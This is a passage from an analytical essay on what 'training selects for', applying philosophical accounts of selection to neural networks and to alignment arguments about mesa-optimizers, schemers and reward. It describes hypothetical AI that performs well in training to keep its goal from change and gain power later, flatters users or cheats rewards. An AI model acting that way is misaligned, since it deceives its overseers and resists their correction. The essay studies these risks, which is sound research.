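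None of this makes the distribution useless for explaining individuals, and here training differs from Sober's populations. The share of dark organisms rose from one generation to the next without any organism changing, but the same seed can go through two different set-ups. If a share *p* of seeds gives a property under one set-up and a share *q* gives it under another, then

$$\text{share of seeds that switch from lacking the property to having it} \;\ge\; q - p$$

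If 10% of networks learn the answer format from a poor training mixture and all of them learn it from a rich one, then at least 90% of the starting points must lead to failure with the poor mixture and success with the rich one. For each of those starting points, the network exists either way, and the mixture explains why it uses the format rather than not. So, unlike a difference in trait frequency between generations, a difference in frequency between set-ups implies that individual networks would have turned out differently under the other set-up.

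In the middle of the range, the explanation depends on which alternative we compare the outcome with, as it did with the famine in India. Suppose a network learned the format from the 10% mixture. The mixture explains why it succeeded when it would have failed with fewer multiple-choice questions, but only something about the seed can explain why it succeeded when another network trained on the same mixture failed.

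### Choosing one run out of twenty

Laboratories often train several networks and keep the best. Suppose 5% of runs produce a network that admits when it doesn't know an answer. If a company trains 20, the chance of getting at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

With 100 runs, the chance of getting at least one network that admits ignorance is over 99%. If the company finds such a network and releases it, that choice explains why the released model admits ignorance, but not why *that network* does, since the network did so before anyone tested it. "The released model", like "the prime minister", describes a role that different individuals could have filled.

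*Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) reports that choosing the best of many training runs gave substantially better results than would be expected from a single run, especially on small datasets. The best run sometimes did as well as newer models trained on more data.

Part of such a gain may be luck in the choice of test images. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines how often one can prove that no small change to an image would alter a network's answer. Seeds that did well on one set of test images also did well on another when the networks were trained to recognise handwritten digits, but the correlation between the two sets was as low as 0.31 for networks trained to detect frost in images of Mars. At that correlation, if the relation is roughly linear, seeds that score two standard deviations above average on the first set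 will score, on average, about 0.6 standard deviations above average on the second.

Sober's distinction between selection *of* and selection *for* applies here. If McCoy and colleagues had kept the network with the best score on the standard test, they would have selected for about one point of accuracy. They would also have got whatever rule that network used for swapped sentences.

Researchers make such choices even when they aren't looking for the best network. Mingard and colleagues discarded runs that never reached zero training error. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) compares a Bayesian theory with networks trained by the optimiser Adam, and acknowledges that the two agree because its procedure leaves out runs that got stuck. A distribution like this is partly the result of filtering, so it shows what successful runs are like but not how often a run succeeds.

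A laboratory can also choose among checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during a run. In most of the model sizes in *PolyPythias*, accuracy fell between about step 10,000 and step 100,000. If an engineer looks through the checkpoints after the run and releases the one from step 10,000, the choice explains only why that copy is in use, since it was already accurate. If the engineer instead watches the scores during the run and halts it at step 10,000, halting explains why the network is more accurate rather than less, because the same network would have become less accurate with more training.

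### Resuming from the winner

The choices described so far are single-step, because they don't change the odds for later runs. They become cumulative in Neander's sense if training resumes from the chosen checkpoint.

Suppose a network needs two abilities. The first can arise only in the first half of training and the second only in the second half, each with a probability of 5%. A laboratory that completes 20 independent runs has about a 5% chance of getting a network with both. With the same amount of training, it could instead stop all 20 runs halfway, pick a network with the first ability, make 20 copies and train each on different data. The chance that at least one of 20 networks gains a given ability is 0.64, so the chance of getting both this way is 0.64 × 0.64, or about 41%.

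This is good evidence for the creative view, but it doesn't affect the dispute over whether selection explains the traits of the individual copies. Each copy still has only a 5% chance of gaining the second ability. If the laboratory had picked a different network, these copies would never have existed, so the laboratory's choice has the same relation to them that selection had to Sober's organism 4.

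The original network is different. Suppose the laboratory makes no copies. It stops training the other 19 networks and continues training the winner, which then gains the second ability. If the laboratory had picked another network, this one would still exist, with the first ability but without the second. The choice determined which network received more training, so it helps explain why this network has the second ability rather than lacks it. Neander's own examples of cumulative selection include no case like this.

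## What "training selects for" means in arguments about AI alignment

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. People who write about it often try to predict what a trained network will aim at by asking what training "selects for". The phrase can mean at least three things:

| Reading | What it claims | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | Most networks that this set-up could produce have X | Many runs with different seeds, or a tested estimate of how such runs end |
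| Update | The updates in this run pushed this network towards X | Checkpoints from the run, and some idea of how the same network would have turned out with a different loss or reward |
| Choice | Developers kept the models that had X | A record of which models they rejected, and why |

Suppose a company's chatbot flatters its users. All three claims may be true of it, but each can also be true without the others. In one case, the model already flattered people in 60% of its replies after learning to predict text, and reinforcement learning reduced this to 50%. Nearly every seed may then produce a flatterer, even though the updates made flattery less common. In a second case, the rewards steadily increased the flattery in this run but would have done so with only one seed in fifty. In a third, the company trained twenty models, three of them happened to flatter, and the testers liked one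 of those three best.

Only the update reading directly concerns why this particular network flatters. The other two readings are about populations, one of possible training runs and the other of finished models.

### Learned optimisers

Much of the vocabulary of this debate comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They called a trained network a mesa-optimizer if it searches through possible plans for ones that score well on some internal objective. They distinguished this internal objective from the base objective, which is the loss or reward that training uses.

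The two objectives may agree on the training data and nowhere else. For example, a network might learn to reach doors in mazes where all the doors are red. It may be aiming for doors or for red things, and nobody could tell which until it met a blue door. A mesa-optimizer is "pseudo-aligned" if its objective matches the base objective only on the training data, and "robustly aligned" if the match holds elsewhere too. One of their arguments for expecting pseudo-alignment runs:

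1. Training judges a network mainly by its outputs on the training data.
2. Many different objectives lead to equally good outputs there.
3. Few of those objectives match the base objective in other situations.
4. So "most mesa-optimizers that do well on the base objective will be pseudo-aligned".

This conclusion rests on a count of possible networks, so it supports the spread reading only if training is about equally likely to end at any of them. The paper later discusses a network that behaves well in training only to protect its objective from change. The objective then hardly affects the network's outputs, so training does little to alter it, and it "crystallizes". Since most of the objectives that fit the data are pseudo-aligned, the paper infers that "the most likely sort of objective to become crystallized is a pseudo-aligned one". This inference uses a count of possible objectives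 to predict what a training run will do.

The same paper contains part of a repair. Gradient descent takes small steps, so it can reach a mesa-optimizer only by a path along which performance improves fairly steadily. Each step also adjusts a parameter given the current values of all the others, so a component that helps only in combination with others will tend to develop late. Aiming at the base objective may require more components than aiming at a stand-in for it, such as redness. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect networks to aim at stand-ins first and perhaps become robustly aligned later. Researchers could test this claim about updates by examining a run's checkpoints in order.

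Their case for deception also depends on updates. In a toy example, a network plays five rounds on a small grid, and the first two are training. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. If it goes to B in the first round, training changes its objective to A, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training rounds, it keeps its objective and can go to B in the other three. The argument doesn't depend on whether a network is just its parameter values, although the example seems to need one network that persists through training. According to a footnote, we can equally well think of a series of "successor agents" linked by updates.

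### Counting schemers

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examined the worry that a model might perform well in training as a way of gaining power later. Carlsmith calls such a model a schemer, and sets out a "strict counting argument" for expecting one:

1. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to get high reward.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because high reward now would serve nearly all of them.
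3. So there are "more" schemers that get high reward than non-schemers that do.
4. So, other things equal, "we should expect SGD to select a schemer".

The last step again needs to know how likely training is to reach each kind of model. Let *n*ₛ and *n*ₒ be the numbers of possible schemers and other models that get high reward, and let *q*ₛ and *q*ₒ be the average chances of training ending at any particular one. Then

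$$P(\text{schemer}) = \frac{n_s\,q_s}{n_s\,q_s + n_o\,q_o}$$

Suppose that, among the models training could produce, there are 1,000 schemers for every non-schemer. If training is equally likely to produce each model, the chance of getting a schemer is 99.9%. If training is 10,000 times more likely to produce any given non-schemer than any given schemer, the chance is about 9%.

Carlsmith doesn't rely on the strict argument, for much this reason. If a town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, Bob may still have gone to a Mexican one because he prefers the food. Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version. In that version, there seem to be lots of ways for a model to end up a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can say why training would avoid it. Carlsmith admits this is "not especially principled". The argument seems best read as advice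 about how unsure to be, not as a claim about any population of networks.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied with a parody that reaches a false conclusion, that trained networks will memorise their data rather than generalise. The argument is that a network must compute a fairly specific function to do well on new data, whereas one that merely memorises its training data can do anything on the rest. There are therefore "more" memorisers, so we should expect training to produce one. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. Networks trained on this problem do generalise, even though there are 19,999 possible answers and a function drawn at random from all those that fit the examples would get only about one new sum in 20,000 right.

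The memorisers also exist in practice. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who trained networks to fit the training data and fail on everything else. The parameters of these networks were often close to those that ordinary training finds. Ordinary training still ended at a network that got 98.5% of new examples right.

This is a good refutation of the strict argument if that argument counts functions. In the comments on the essay, Evan Hubinger and others replied that one should count the ways of implementing each function, which favours simple functions. In a network with 20 on-off parameters, a rule that fixes five of them leaves 15 free, so 2¹⁵, or 32,768, settings implement it. A long list of memorised answers that fixes 15 parameters leaves five free, so only 2⁵, or 32, settings implement it. This kind of count predicts that networks generalise, and it resembles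 the comparison Mingard and colleagues made between training and guess-and-check.

But it is now a different argument. One commenter asked what counting the options still adds once we weight them by simplicity. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, nearly every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6. Another commenter answered that a weighted count is still a count, and that on any reasonable weighting most of the weight falls on goals other than the intended one. To support the spread reading with that answer, we would need an estimate of how many parameter settings produce schemers, and evidence that training ends in each region of parameter space about as often as its size suggests, which seems to be only roughly true.

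The parody is also an imperfect parallel. Memorisers fail on new examples, but a capable schemer would get those right, whatever its goal. So networks' ability to generalise is weaker evidence against schemers than against memorisers. On the other hand, scheming takes extra reasoning, and training may favour models that do without it.

Belrose and Pope conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Defeating an argument for a high probability doesn't establish a low one, so this figure must rest on their other evidence. They point out, for instance, that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues. This evidence about training is relevant but seems too general to support such a precise figure.

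*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) restates the problem using Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the circle, and a random straight line joins two points on the circle. The probability that this line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if we choose the line's two ends at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the line's midpoint at random inside the circle. "Random" has no definite meaning here until someone specifies how to choose the line.

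Counting possible goals raises the same problem, because there are many ways to divide up goals, but counting training runs largely avoids it, since the laboratory decides how to draw the seeds. In the discussion below the post, its author makes a similar point about animals. The author supposes that very few of the DNA sequences that could produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce legs, but evolution has produced legs easily enough.

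A critic in the same discussion argued that under almost any method of choosing goals, ones friendly to humans would be rare unless somebody built them into the method. This may be true, but developers do try to build them in, through the data and the rewards. We can't tell how well that works by counting possible goals without considering training.

### What reward does to one network

Carlsmith treats arguments about the path training takes separately from arguments about the finished model. In one path argument, a long-term goal might arise by itself and survive because it happens to go with good performance. In another, the updates might create such a goal because it would lead to higher reward. "Training selects for scheming" could describe either, but they differ much as Neander's persistence and creation questions do. The goal can survive as long as training doesn't remove it, but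 training can create it only if each of a series of small steps towards scheming raises the reward. Carlsmith regards this requirement as a serious difficulty.

Even if training produced a schemer, training might not explain the schemer's particular goal. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with the point that once a model pursues reward as a means to a long-term goal, any other long-term goal would produce the same behaviour, so its goal could drift. Hubinger and colleagues expected such a goal to be effectively locked in, apart from random drift. In either case, the reward would explain why the model performs well rather than badly, but not why its goal is paperclips rather than staples. Similarly, the loss in the two-weight network explained the product of the weights but not their signs.

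Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues from the update reading throughout. Many people assumed that reinforcement learning produces systems that want reward. But a reward is just a number that the training program uses in changing the network, and Turner writes that it "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". Suppose someone rewards a robot for putting rubbish in a bin:

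1. The reward strengthens the computations that led to the act, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it.
2. Thoughts about reward played no part in the act, so the reward doesn't strengthen them.
3. So the robot will probably come to pursue tidiness, or something like it, and not reward.

Turner considers the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. Turner agrees that it does, but replies that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing animals that aim at genetic fitness. Selection for reward is also equally strong selection for anything that always accompanies reward in training, such as reaching red objects when the goal is the only red thing around. (Sober would call some of this selection *of* a trait and not selection *for* it.)

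This reply succeeds against anyone who infers a network's aim directly from its reward. But the "probably" in step 3 is a forecast about many possible runs, while the first two steps describe runs in which the network wasn't already thinking about reward. Turner accepts that reward would strengthen such thoughts if the network already had them. The forecast therefore depends on how often networks start out thinking about reward, and language models start with a great deal learned from text. Turner had not yet analysed that case. Turner later restricted the essay to one family of methods, and *When Is Reward Ever the Optimization Target?* reports an objection from the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

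*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) combines the readings more explicitly. In this model, the competitors are "cognitive patterns", computations inside a network that affect what it does. Training selects a pattern if the pattern gains influence. One could measure a pattern's influence by disabling it and seeing how much the probabilities of the network's actions change. This is selection among the parts of one individual, like selection among a patient's B cells, so it can explain why the whole network behaves as it does.

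On this model, a pattern gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. Three kinds of motivation could do this about equally well:

- The network aims at reward, or at keeping its influence, for its own sake.
- It has some other long-term goal and treats influence as a means to it.
- It has a patchwork of narrower habits that together earn high reward in training.

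All three can produce the same behaviour in training, so the rewards alone can't determine which one results. Mallen and Shlegeris therefore add what they call implicit priors, such as a preference for simple goals, habits learned from text, and the number of goals that would lead to scheming. They compare the result to Bayes' rule, with the rewards as evidence that updates the priors. This seems to be the best available way to fix arguments about what training selects for. But its conclusions are only as reliable as the priors, and counting the goals that lead to scheming is no more reliable as one of those priors than it was as an argument by itself.

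They also give reasons why a network may not acquire the behaviour that its rewards favour most. It can't be rewarded for something it never tries, and they think many current models finish training without trying some ways of cheating that would have been rewarded. A model might also try a clumsy cheat early on, be penalised, and never discover a subtler one. In such a run, the rewards favour cheating in general, but the updates push this network away from it.

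Mallen and Shlegeris also think earlier writers paid too little attention to the choices developers make between training and release. A company may reject one model and release another, which is the choice reading. But if a bad test result leads it to change the rewards and train the same model further, its choice helps explain that model's behaviour. Tests and rewards can also favour different traits. A model that wants reward might do something harmful in a test that offers reward for it, and the company might then reject the model.

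Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) extends this model, arguing that the reasons for expecting AIs to seek reward are also reasons for expecting them to seek related things, such as continued influence. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the Role of the Behavioral Selection Model* (2026), acknowledges that the model leaves out how an AI's own reflection might change its motivations, and says that reflection could turn out to be their main cause.

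### Following an unwanted trait through training

In Soubki and colleagues' experiment, a model came to follow users' wrong hints only if enough of the hints in training were right. This is the kind of evidence that supports the update reading. If the runs started from the same parameters, then the same network would have lacked the habit had too few of its training hints been right. Showing that such training *generally* produces the habit would require repeating the experiment with other seeds and other models.

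Barzdukas and colleagues' experiment with Alice and Bob is stronger evidence of the same kind, because they trained the same mixed model in both directions, and the rewards determined which type of question it came to refuse. But reinforcement learning only spread refusals the model had already learned, and the researchers had built the two characters into it, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce a similar result.

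A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay mentions an experiment that is more relevant to the spread reading. Langosco and colleagues (2023) trained a network on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far right of the level, and the network learned to go right instead of going for the coin. Placing the coin at random in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed this. A huge number of strange rules would also have fitted the new training data, so someone who simply counted the rules would have predicted another failure. But a network that plays a simple video game can't scheme, so the result is better evidence about counting arguments in general than about schemers.

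Even a careful statement of the spread reading may need a number instead of a yes or no. Saying that "training selects for word-matching" in McCoy and colleagues' 100 networks would hide how widely the networks varied. One could report what share of them used this shortcut, but would still have to test each network to find out whether it did.

### Forecasting a model and diagnosing one

Someone who makes counting arguments can fairly reply that they are forecasting, and that a forecast doesn't have to explain any individual. When a company is deciding whether to start a training run, there is no finished network to examine. If 30% of runs under its set-up would produce a schemer, 30% is the right forecast for the next one, and the company may well decide the risk is too high. This decision doesn't depend on whether the Negative View is true or whether selection can explain one network's goal.

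Once the network exists, however, the 30% is only a starting point. Suppose a test catches 90% of schemers and wrongly flags 10% of other models. If the network passes, the chance that it is a schemer falls to

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.1}{0.3 \times 0.1 + 0.7 \times 0.9} \approx 4.5\%$$

and if it fails, the chance rises to about 79%. If schemers pass the test as often as other models do, the result changes nothing and the figure stays at 30%. The population-level claim therefore matters most when we have no good way to examine the individual.

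The company also can't determine from a forecast what to do about a trait it finds. If the rewards made its chatbot flatter people, the company can change the rewards. If the chatbot already flattered people before reinforcement learning began, it may keep doing so even if the company stops rewarding flattery. If the testers preferred a flattering model to others that didn't flatter, the company may be able to release one of the others.

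A diagnosis that is correct at the end of training may also become wrong later. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that a model's motivations could change while people are using it, for example as copies of the model influence one another through shared context. What training selected for, on any of the three readings, would then explain only part of what the model does.
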